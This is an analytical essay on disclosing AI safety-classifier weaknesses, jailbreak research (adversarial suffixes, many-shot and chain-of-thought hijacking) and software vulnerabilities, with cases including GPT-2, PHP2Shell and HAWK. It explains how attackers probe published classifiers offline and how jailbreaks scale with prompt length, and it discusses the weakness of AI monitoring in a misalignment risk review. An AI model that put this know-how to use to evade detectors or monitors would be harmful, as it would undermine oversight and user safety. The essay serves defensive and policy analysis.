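Some developers release the weights of their safety classifiers. Meta did so with Llama Guard in 2023 and OpenAI with gpt-oss-safeguard in 2025. Both are language models that read text instead of activations, so a company can use them with almost any chatbot. Llama Guard sorts prompts and answers by category of harm. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the operator writes a policy, and the model reasons about whether a text breaks it.

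Public weights help small companies that can't afford to build their own classifier. They also let researchers test the classifier on whatever they like, for example to find out whether it flags harmless messages more often in some dialects. Others can then repeat the test on the same version.

Attackers can also test a published classifier as many times as they like. They can run a million variations of a harmful request through it on their own computer and send the real service only those that pass, so the operator never sees the failures. This works less well if the operator has retrained the classifier, changed the policy or added another detector, but the attacker still starts with much better guesses.

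Companies that host powerful models have good reason to keep their own detectors private, even though public classifiers are valuable to everyone else. A company that uses a public classifier can get some of the benefits of both by adding a private one as a second check.

### Whether a detector has a replaceable key

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if it fell into enemy hands. The modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. Modern ciphers follow it, so anyone can read how they work. Their security depends on the key, a random number. If it leaks, the owner can replace it at once, and knowing the old key doesn't help anyone find the new one.

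Google and Anthropic seem to follow the principle by publishing the method and keeping the weights secret. But the weights make a poor key because the developer trains them to recognise real signs of harm rather than choosing them at random. A probe retrained on the same data will probably learn much the same signs, so a prompt that fooled the old probe may well fool the new one. Google trained each of its designs from 100 random starting points. For the simplest probe, which averages its scores, the typical run had an overall error of 6.4% and the best possible run 6.1%. This small difference gives little reason to think that retraining alone makes a new key, although two probes with the same error rate can still miss different attacks. Some of the more complex designs varied much more.

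An attacker also doesn't need the weights to get past a detector. Any of a huge number of phrasings might work, and each refusal gives the attacker a hint about what to change. By contrast, someone guessing a cipher's 128-bit key has to find the right one among about $3 \times 10^{38}$ possible keys, and a nearly correct guess doesn't help. In laboratory settings, researchers have defeated detectors that read activations.

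Retraining is more useful when the developer adds new data. Sharma and colleagues generate training examples from written rules about what is harmful and what is allowed, so they can revise the rules and generate new examples when a new threat appears. Retraining this way resembles a software patch more than a change of key, because it fixes weaknesses the developer knows about and may leave others unfixed.

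Using different kinds of detector makes an attack harder, since one prompt has to get past them all. Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on about 7,000 attempted jailbreaks and found that their probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a small classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute. But the detectors were trained on much the same data, so they may still miss some of the same attacks.

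Limits on use can make up for some of what a detector misses. Google's probe missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks. If each attempt had that chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts would be

$$1 - 0.976^n$$

which is about 22% for ten attempts and 91% for a hundred. Real attempts aren't independent, but the example shows why a host should care how often someone can try. The host can also notice the failures. When Anthropic counted attempts in its bounty programme, it included only participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused by the classifier, a hundred times the rate for ordinary traffic. A host could use the same signal to slow down or suspend accounts, though a patient attacker could spread the attempts over many of them.

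None of these measures is a key in Kerckhoffs's sense, but they give hosted models an advantage over open-weight ones. For gpt-oss-safeguard, the operator's policy is closer to a key because the operator can keep it private and rewrite it in minutes, but an attacker can guess most of a policy on explosives. Developers would be safer if they tested their detectors against people who have the weights and treated secrecy as extra protection.

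### When secrecy hides weak monitoring

Secrecy also protects a company from criticism. A poor detector's weights and failures are useful to attackers, so the company has a plausible safety reason to withhold the evidence that the detector works badly.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developers didn't intend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the conclusion was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public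 evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

The report's appendix on monitoring covers Anthropic's own use of its models, so the review isn't evidence against the detector that protects Claude from jailbreaks. Anthropic may also have had good reason to withhold the examples. But someone who read only the public version would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring. METR could correct that view without publishing the examples, so at least in this case the public could find out that the monitoring was weak without learning how to evade it.

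### What evaluators may publish

This kind of check depends on whether the company can stop the evaluator from publishing. For the August report, Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR says the publication review didn't change its conclusions. Similarly, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the evaluation of its model GPT-5.6 Sol that METR (2026) published in June.

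Both companies have since changed their terms. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access much like an employee's. The company says it can't publish everything about its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto the team's reports, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) says it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

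OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). They are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, the company that filtered harmful features from its dictionaries. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessor to delay publication.

When a detector has a weakness, delaying publication of the details is better than redacting them permanently, because they become less dangerous once the company has fixed the weakness. Delay works less well for trade secrets, since no fix makes them safe to publish. It can also keep a serious finding from the public while people are still using the model, so an assessor needs to be able to say early that a problem exists.

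Under Anthropic's new terms, redaction can still remove important evidence. The first major report under those terms, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concerns how far AI speeds up the company's research, not its detectors. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. It had redacted nothing from the earlier report, when it still had a veto, but the second report drew on much deeper access and covered a more commercially sensitive subject.

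METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to say whether METR's findings depended on it. Readers of the November report therefore know they have to take much of it on trust.

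## Staged releases and advance warnings in AI research

METR and the other evaluators negotiate with a company over what they may publish about its private systems. Instead of withholding their own work when it could help attackers, researchers can release it in stages, as OpenAI did with a language model in 2019, or first warn whoever can fix the flaw, as several groups have done with jailbreaks since 2023.

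### GPT-2 in four stages

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue an opening line for several coherent paragraphs. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said that OpenAI would release only a much smaller version and withhold the full model, the training data and the training code. The company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam. It knew that some other researchers could rebuild the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the problem. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

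In May OpenAI committed itself to releasing larger versions step by step:

| Month in 2019 | Largest model released | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four sizes, to help people build detectors |
| August | 774 million | A template agreement for sharing models with research partners |
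| November | 1.5 billion | A detector for GPT-2's text |

Between stages of GPT-2's release, OpenAI looked for misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). The company found some discussion of misusing GPT-2 but no code for doing so, and the people discussing it seemed to lack the skill to do it. OpenAI thought press coverage of the February announcement had prompted much of the discussion, which had declined by mid-May. The digital-rights group EFF had warned in February that hinting at dangers without evidence carried its own risks.

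This monitoring could detect amateurs and people building spam tools, but not well-funded groups working for a state. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this and thought the staged release would mainly affect less skilled attackers anyway.

Four research partners studied the larger models before their release, and their results gave OpenAI reasons both for and against going ahead. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. At Cornell, researchers asked people to rate the credibility of text from three sizes of the model. The average scores were 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full one. OpenAI treated the small rise between the last two as a reason to release the full model, but the rise from the 355-million model, the largest available until August, was more than four times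 as large.

The detector OpenAI released with the full GPT-2 model in November 2019 raised the same problem as a published probe, because attackers could use it to learn how to avoid detection. OpenAI said it was releasing it to help research. The detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI thought it needed support from other evidence, such as when and from where someone had posted a message.

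### The students who rebuilt it

Other people could decide for themselves when to release a similar model. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, wrote in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would publish his own full-sized version of GPT-2 on 1 July 2019 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He changed his mind after talking to other researchers. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none of them had released a full-sized model.

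In August 2019, two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience of language models replicated the full version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had withheld. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the value of the computing at about $50,000. They argued that withholding the model gave little protection because many others could do the same, and that researchers needed such models to detect machine-written text. They also published their reconstruction of the training data, which people were still downloading almost 500,000 times a month in April 2023, according to Brown University's *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

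OpenAI's nine-month delay therefore kept a model of this kind from the public for only about six months. Others had released larger models by November, but OpenAI kept to its schedule until then because it wanted to give future developers a complete test case.

OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse and recommended combining staged release with research partnerships. The lack of visible misuse is only weak evidence that the staging worked. By November, the students' version had been available for more than two months, and OpenAI hadn't seen anyone misuse that either, so GPT-2 may not have been very useful to attackers.

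The firmest lesson was that laboratories need to communicate better before publication, as Solaiman and colleagues recommended. They had mostly been unable to find out how far other laboratories had got with their own versions, which they needed to know to judge how long a delay would last.

A staged release also fails if somebody leaks the later stages. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only on its own servers and planned to release the weights later. The weights leaked after 12 days, as *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts.

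Staging would have bought even less time for the refusal direction, which was far cheaper to reproduce than GPT-2.

### Three jailbreaks and the warnings before them

For a hosted model, researchers can warn the developer privately and publish later. Three well-known jailbreak papers did this, with different results.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (July 2023) describes an automated way to find strings of apparent nonsense that make a chat model comply with harmful requests. Its first author, Andy Zou, later led *Representation Engineering*, which tested a defence against such strings. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) describes an attack that takes advantage of the very long prompts newer models accept by filling them with examples of a chatbot complying. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that long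 stretches of harmless reasoning can make a model less likely to refuse.

| Jailbreak | Who heard first | How far ahead | What developers could fix | What the researchers published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense strings | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta | Earlier the same week for the first three | The particular strings they saw | The method and some of the strings |
| Many-shot | Other AI developers and some academics | Not stated | Much of it, by screening prompts | The full study |
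| Chain-of-thought hijacking | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly others | Not stated | Several companies were still evaluating fixes | The study and limited code, without harmful payloads |

In 2023, a few days' notice gave AI companies enough time to block a list of strings but not to redesign a safeguard. Metz (2023) reported in *The New York Times* that the researchers had warned Anthropic, Google and OpenAI earlier in the week of publication, and they also warned Meta, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #17*. A longer wait probably wouldn't have produced a full repair, because nearly a decade of research had failed to stop similar attacks on image-recognition systems. The team withheld some strings to limit misuse, but this did little good because readers could use the published method to generate as many new ones as they wanted.

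In their ethics section, the researchers argued that any dedicated team would have found the technique, that similar methods were already in print and that hand-written jailbreaks circulated widely. As with the refusal direction, this argument is stronger for skilled attackers than for people who could only run a method someone else invented. The researchers called the added harm small "for the time being" and expected the risks to grow as people gave models more to do.

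Anthropic was in a better position with many-shot jailbreaking because it had found a flaw in its own product. It could protect Claude before publishing, and it briefed competitors whose models had the same weakness. Like Nanda later that month, it reasoned that models couldn't yet do catastrophic harm and that it was better to work on the problem before they could. It also thought others would soon discover the attack independently.

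Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many Shot Jailbreaking*, explain why training the model to resist was only a partial fix. If the prompt contains $n$ examples, the probability $P$ of a harmful answer roughly follows

$$-\log P = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

where a larger value on the left means a harmful answer is less likely. Further safety training raised $C$ but hardly changed $\alpha$, the rate at which additional examples wear down the model's resistance. Suppose that $K$ is zero, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and training doubles $C$. An attacker then needs four times as many examples to get back to the same probability. But the longest prompts that models could accept had grown about 250-fold since the start of 2023, from about 4,000 tokens to a million, which gave attackers plenty of room for more examples.

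Adding a warning to the text before the model read it worked much better, reducing the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% in one test. Anil and colleagues hadn't yet measured how much the warning would interfere with ordinary use, and Anthropic was still watching for variants that might get past such defences. Capping the length of prompts would have stopped the attack entirely, but it would also have prevented customers from using the long prompts they wanted.

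Zhao and colleagues gave developers the most help of the three teams, including logs, code, prompts and an offer of assistance. All the developers they name acknowledged the warning, but several were still evaluating fixes when the team wrote its impact statement, so the team didn't wait for every fix before publishing. Like Anthropic, the team doesn't say how much notice it gave. Giving the date of the warning would let readers judge whether the developers had a real chance to respond.

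### One report for every affected developer

All three attacks worked on models from several companies. The 2023 team hadn't set out to attack hosted models. They first got their method working on Meta's open model, and then Zifan Wang tried it on ChatGPT, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*. If he had told only OpenAI, the other companies would have learned of the flaw when it became public.

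*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, March 2025) proposes a three-part system for reporting AI flaws. The first part is a standard report form. A chatbot may answer the same prompt differently each time, so one screenshot shows only that a failure is possible. The group's own summary, Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), recommends that reports also state how often the bad output appears across relevant prompts. A developer can then compare reports and decide which flaw to fix first.

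The proposal also includes legal protection, often called a safe harbour. Testing a safeguard usually means asking for something the developer's terms of use forbid, so an honest researcher risks losing an account or being sued. Companies would promise not to punish researchers who follow certain rules, such as not harming real users, protecting people's privacy and giving the company a chance to respond before publication.

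Finally, a central body would pass each report to every developer it might affect. In July 2026 some of the same researchers released a working demonstration called FLARE-AI. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that filling in the forms to report one flaw to a dozen organisations could otherwise take a day or more. FLARE-AI requires six answers and allows up to 30. It then suggests who should receive the report, though at launch only a few organisations had agreed to accept reports directly.

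One of its routes leads to the CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated fixes for software flaws since 1988. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the centre's staff can review a report and arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and integrators. They already know how to handle a flaw that many products share. But coordination won't create a fix for something like the nonsense strings, and if no developer can offer one, the centre will still have to decide when to publish. In software, researchers often set a deadline for publication.

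Companies can also warn each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has an information-sharing agreement with members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, want members to use the agreement more and to publish how much they use it. Until members publish this, outsiders can't easily tell whether a jailbreak reported to one company will reach the others.

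### What laboratories accept, and what they let researchers publish

Many companies don't want jailbreak reports. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found an acceptance rate of 27% for jailbreaks and 45% for harmful or unsafe outputs. Of the vendors it studied, 44% had policies that didn't mention AI.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave surveyed the largest developers in August 2026. Both have a stake in the subject, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several of these companies. They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies pay for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but researchers must first be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants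 to disclose a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after it has been fixed. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

Some secrecy is justified because a prompt that gets weapons instructions from a model is dangerous until the company fixes the flaw, and may remain dangerous for other models afterwards. But a permanent ban on disclosure also keeps researchers from saying that they found a serious flaw, or how long the company took to fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let companies keep harmful answers and full prompts secret but allow researchers to publish a general account after the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed, which seems a better balance. They also point out that current agreements don't clearly allow a researcher to warn a second company whose model has the same flaw, which defeats much of the purpose of reporting it.

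Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google argues that such problems need long-term work across disciplines and directs users to feedback buttons in its products, which let them flag a bad answer but not explain the method behind it. SpaceXAI provides an email address, which Barton-Cooper used in October 2025 to report a jailbreak that produced detailed guidance on a chemical weapon. The only response was an automated reply, though Zhao and colleagues say that xAI acknowledged their report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have often needed personal contacts, which an unknown researcher won't have, to get a company's attention.

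Anthropic's newest programme is more open. In June 2026, days after Claude Fable 5 launched, the US government cut off access to it, reportedly because of a jailbreak that unlocked help with hacking. When the model returned in July, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, to collect jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to assist with cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone may submit without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may publish once they agree the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other affected companies.

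The programme doesn't pay, however, and it covers only hacking and only Fable 5. Anthropic has argued that without well-paid ways to report jailbreaks, some people may sell them on the black market. An unpaid programme suits academics who want to publish, but it gives someone looking for money little reason to report a jailbreak to Anthropic instead of selling it.

### Rating a jailbreak's severity

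A company that receives many reports needs to know which ones are urgent. Anthropic published a draft scale alongside the HackerOne programme, developed with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It runs from CJS-0, which is informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

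- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort and skill an attacker needs to use it
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it

The total sets a minimum level, which Anthropic can raise but not lower. Anthropic can raise the level if, for example, no fix is likely soon or the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another. A jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's existing abilities gets CJS-0 whatever its other scores.

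The first criterion, uplift, depends on when the model answers. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Finding it then would have given an attacker something new. Security scanners now detect it, so the same answer today would add nothing.

The score on the fourth criterion depends on what the researcher does. A jailbreak that is already public gets the maximum score, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher is keeping secret, can get zero. This is sensible for deciding what to fix today, because publication makes an attack easier to obtain. But giving a secret jailbreak a zero means assuming that nobody else has found it. In 2024, Anthropic suspected that others might already have discovered many-shot jailbreaking.

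Until recently, each company graded jailbreaks by its own private rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that companies have an incentive to play down serious jailbreaks. A published scale gives researchers grounds to challenge a low score. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would go further and have an independent body grade every report, tell all the affected companies at once and publish how long each takes to respond.

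### Models that nobody can update

Advance warning helps least with open-weight models, because the developer can't update copies people have already downloaded. After the 2023 team's warning, Meta could only try to make its next model more resistant.

The many businesses that run open-weight models on their own servers can still act on a warning by adding a filter for their customers, much as the developer of a hosted model would. A report that reaches only the original developer won't help these businesses, which is a good reason for the CERT Coordination Center to include vendors and integrators. The filters won't stop an attacker who runs a private copy of the model.

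A warning is most useful before the developer publishes the weights, when the developer can still change the model or postpone the release, as Z.ai did for two weeks with GLM-5.3. Outside researchers can warn the developer that early only if they have access to the unreleased model or have found the same weakness in an earlier version.

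## Software vulnerabilities: deadlines, patches and public exploit code

AI researchers who warn a developer before publishing a jailbreak follow a practice from software security. People who find flaws in software have argued since the early 1990s about whom to tell and when. Most now accept some form of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. Economists and security researchers have measured how publication affects patches and attacks, but such measurements are still rare for AI.

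### Secrecy, full disclosure and the compromise

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) opened in 1988, after the Morris worm disrupted a large part of the early internet. In its first years, the centre passed reports of flaws to software vendors privately and generally published an advisory only once a patch was ready. Researchers complained that vendors without a deadline had little reason to hurry. In 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list whose members posted full details of flaws, often with exploit code that others could run.

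Supporters of full disclosure argued that attackers might already know about a flaw, so secrecy might hide it only from the people at risk. Administrators who know about a flaw can switch off the affected feature while they wait for a patch. Exploit code lets them check that the patch works and keeps the vendor from dismissing the flaw as theoretical. The security writer Bruce Schneier argued in a 2007 essay that vendors treat secret flaws as a public-relations problem and fix flaws mainly because publication embarrasses them.

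Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, argued the opposite in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001). Several internet worms had spread that year, and he blamed researchers for publishing instructions that helped people build them. He thought administrators needed a patch but didn't need to know how to attack the flaw. But one of those worms, Code Red, used a flaw that Microsoft had patched about a month earlier. Keeping the flaw secret until the patch was ready wouldn't have protected the many people who hadn't installed it.

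A deadline is a compromise that gives the vendor some time without publicity and lets the researcher publish even if the vendor does nothing. In 2010 Microsoft began calling this "coordinated" disclosure instead of "responsible" disclosure. The older term had implied that anyone who published earlier was irresponsible.

### How long to wait

| Rule | Time before publication | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
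| CERT/CC | 45 days after the first report, with or without a patch | Sooner if attackers are using the flaw, later if the fix requires a new technical standard |
| Google Project Zero | 90 days for the vendor to fix the flaw, then 30 days for users to install the fix | 7 days for the fix if attackers are using the flaw, and up to 14 extra days if a fix is nearly ready |
| ISO/IEC 29147 | No fixed period | None needed |

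CERT/CC adopted its 45-day disclosure deadline in 2000 to balance the public's need to know against the vendor's need for time. The centre often deals with flaws that affect many vendors, and a common deadline keeps the slowest vendor from delaying the others.

Project Zero, a team at Google, has looked for flaws in Google's and other companies' software since 2014. It originally published the details of a flaw as soon as a patch came out. Vendors objected that this helped attackers before users had installed the patch, so in 2021 the team began waiting 30 days after a patch before publishing. A vendor that misses the 90-day deadline doesn't get the extra 30 days. Before the deadline existed, some vendors took more than six months to fix a flaw. By early 2020, vendors met the deadline for 97.7% of the flaws the team reported.

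In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of earlier public notice. Within a week of reporting a flaw, it now publishes the names of the vendor and product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires. The team had noticed that fixes often reached users late because other companies had to build them into their own products first. With the earlier notice, those companies know to expect a fix. Attackers also learn which product to examine, but Project Zero thought this risk acceptable because it publishes no technical details in the notice.

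ISO/IEC 29147, an international standard first published in 2014 and last revised in 2018, gives vendors guidance on receiving vulnerability reports, communicating with finders and publishing advisories that users can act on. Vendors differ too much for one deadline to suit them all, but every vendor can provide a monitored address for vulnerability reports.

From 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in their product. Dozens of security experts objected in 2023 that this would give governments a collection of unfixed flaws, which spies could use or thieves could steal.

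### From private report to installed fix

In early 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the Domain Name System, which translates web addresses into the numbers that computers use to find each other. An attacker could have used it to send a bank's customers to a fake website. The flaw was in the system's design, so many companies' products had it.

Kaminsky reported the flaw privately, and on 31 March engineers from several vendors met at Microsoft's headquarters to agree on a fix. The vendors released their patches together on 8 July, with a public notice that urged administrators to install them but didn't explain the attack. Kaminsky planned to explain it on 6 August. The patches made all forged replies harder to produce, so they revealed less about the attack than a narrower fix would have.

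On 21 July another researcher published a good guess at the attack, and a security company that knew the details accidentally posted them the same day. Working exploit code followed within days. Administrators had 13 days to install the patch before the details became public, instead of the planned 29, but they would have had none without the coordination.

### What publication does to patches and attacks

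*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq, to test whether vendors patch flaws faster once the flaws are public. At any given moment, a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch if the flaw was public. For example, if a vendor had a 1% chance each day of releasing a patch for a secret flaw, half of such flaws would still be unpatched after 68 days. If publication raised the daily chance to 2.5%, half would be patched by day 28.

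Publication also affects attackers. For *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang counted attacks on decoy computers. On average, flaws that were both public and patched drew more attacks than secret flaws or public ones without a patch. When a vendor disclosed a secret flaw by releasing a patch for it, attacks jumped and then gradually declined.

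Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) used intrusion alerts from a security company's clients to compare attacks on flaws that researchers had disclosed fully with attacks on flaws they had first disclosed only to a limited group. Attacks on the fully disclosed flaws began sooner and reached more clients, but the total number of attacks was about the same for both. If that result holds generally, a short delay is most useful when defenders can use the time to install a patch or other protection.

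Secrecy also has a downside. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2012) searched data from 11 million computers for attacks on flaws that weren't yet public. It identified 18 such flaws, which attackers had used for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by a factor of up to 100,000. The earlier attacks were few and probably targeted, while the later ones hit anyone who hadn't patched.

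Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute reported in 2018 that attackers were about seven times as likely to use a flaw if exploit code for it was public. But people prefer to write exploit code for flaws that attackers would want anyway, so the code can't have caused the whole difference. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2020) studied about 76,000 flaws and found that attackers had used roughly 5.5% of them. Only about half of the exploited flaws had public exploit code, so many attackers evidently wrote their own or got it privately. Publishing the code probably matters most for attackers who couldn't do either.

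### PHP2Shell: a leak before the fix

PHP is a programming language used by about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers fixed two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

The maintainers had seen signs of one of them in 2024, when a developer came across it while fixing something else, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Nobody then knew how to exploit it. The security team drafted several repairs, but each risked breaking existing software, making servers easier to crash or forcing changes to many add-ons. The team worked by consensus and couldn't agree on a repair, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure". Because PHP's own developer had found the problem, no outside researcher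 had set a deadline.

On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported a working attack it had found during an audit under an OpenAI programme. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day. The team made the fix its top priority and had it ready in about ten weeks, which is longer than CERT/CC's 45-day deadline but well within Project Zero's 90 days.

Some of those weeks went on delivery. The PHP project publishes source code, which other organisations turn into the software people install. Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, describes how the team prepared the fix with Linux distributors, helped adapt it for versions that PHP no longer supports and gave firewall companies time to write rules that would block attacks on unpatched sites. Close to 100 vendors were waiting for the same release, planned for 22 October. Then the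 plan began to come apart:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 October | Chainguard, a supplier of ready-built software, hears that something is coming in PHP and finds the flaw itself that night |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempt to exploit it |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' identification numbers circulate online |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif accidentally publishes a video of its exploit at work |
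| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes fixed builds |
| 21 October, 14:00 | The coordinated release, a day early |

The forum user who leaked the numbers hadn't known there was an embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. The numbers contained no technical details. Constantin (2026) reports in *A structural failure* that the Foundation brought the release forward by only a day, because distributors were still packaging the fix and many users would have had no easy way to install it. Redmond (2026) notes in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* that PHP had reserved the right in its public notice to release earlier if details came out or attacks began.

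Chainguard's decision caused the sharpest dispute, which Barnes (2026) describes in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*. Dan Lorenc, the company's chief executive, said other security vendors had confirmed attacks, which justified an early release under the disclosure guidelines. Chainguard had also found the flaw in one night with its own tools, an AI model and a basic prompt, so he assumed others could too. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that vendors had seen people probing for the flaw but no successful exploit. Barnes sides with the Foundation, arguing that an embargo is useless if probing is enough to end it, because somebody is always probing.

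Amazon's record gives Lorenc's fear some support. In *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, Whittaker (2026) takes it as a sign that a few skilled attackers had stolen the details or found the flaw themselves. But publishing the builds was a poor response to that risk, because anyone could compare them with the old ones to find the flaw, while most PHP users had to wait another six hours for a fix.

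Arghire reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) that mass activity began shortly after the release. But the wave of break-ins that many expected had still not come by 30 October. The flaws were hard to exploit, and in late October the analyst Adrian Sanabria wrote that none of the public exploits seemed to work. Calif and another firm, Trail of Bits, had working exploits but kept them private. Holding back the exploit code probably gave defenders time that the leak had taken away.

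That time was useful only to people who could get a patch. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) cites an estimate by the security firm Cisco Talos that roughly half of vulnerable PHP systems may never receive one. A scan found at least 758,000 internet addresses running versions that PHP no longer supports. Even administrators who had patched promptly had to patch again after 19 November, when PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, one of them left by an incomplete repair of PHP2Shell, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026).

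### HAWK: a flaw in something nobody used yet

Publishing a working attack is much safer when no system in use is vulnerable to it. HAWK is a digital signature method, used to prove that a message is authentic. Researchers at Leiden University and elsewhere designed it to withstand attacks by quantum computers, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was considering it as a standard.

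In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakens the HAWK signature scheme. Claude Mythos Preview worked out the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000, while people mostly managed the project and checked the computations. The attack uses a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that nobody had exploited before.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, so they had at least four weeks before publication on 28 July. Anthropic also released code that recovers a secret key. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the code works only on HAWK-256, the smaller version, and takes about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. PostQuantum.com reported in September that the designers had withdrawn HAWK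 the day after publication.

With PHP, a public exploit could have led to thousands of break-ins. HAWK protected nobody's data, so other cryptographers could run the code to check the attack. Its designers also didn't need a patch or time for users to install one. The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* notes that NIST's review exists to find weaknesses, and that researchers had broken an earlier candidate in about an hour on a laptop. If the same discovery had come a few years later, it might have required replacing signatures in products all over the world at a time when an AI model could already find the attack.

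### Project Glasswing: giving defenders the tool first

Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher temporarily keeps one flaw secret. In April 2026, Anthropic tried to withhold Claude Mythos Preview, a tool that could find thousands of flaws, by giving access only to selected defenders through Project Glasswing.

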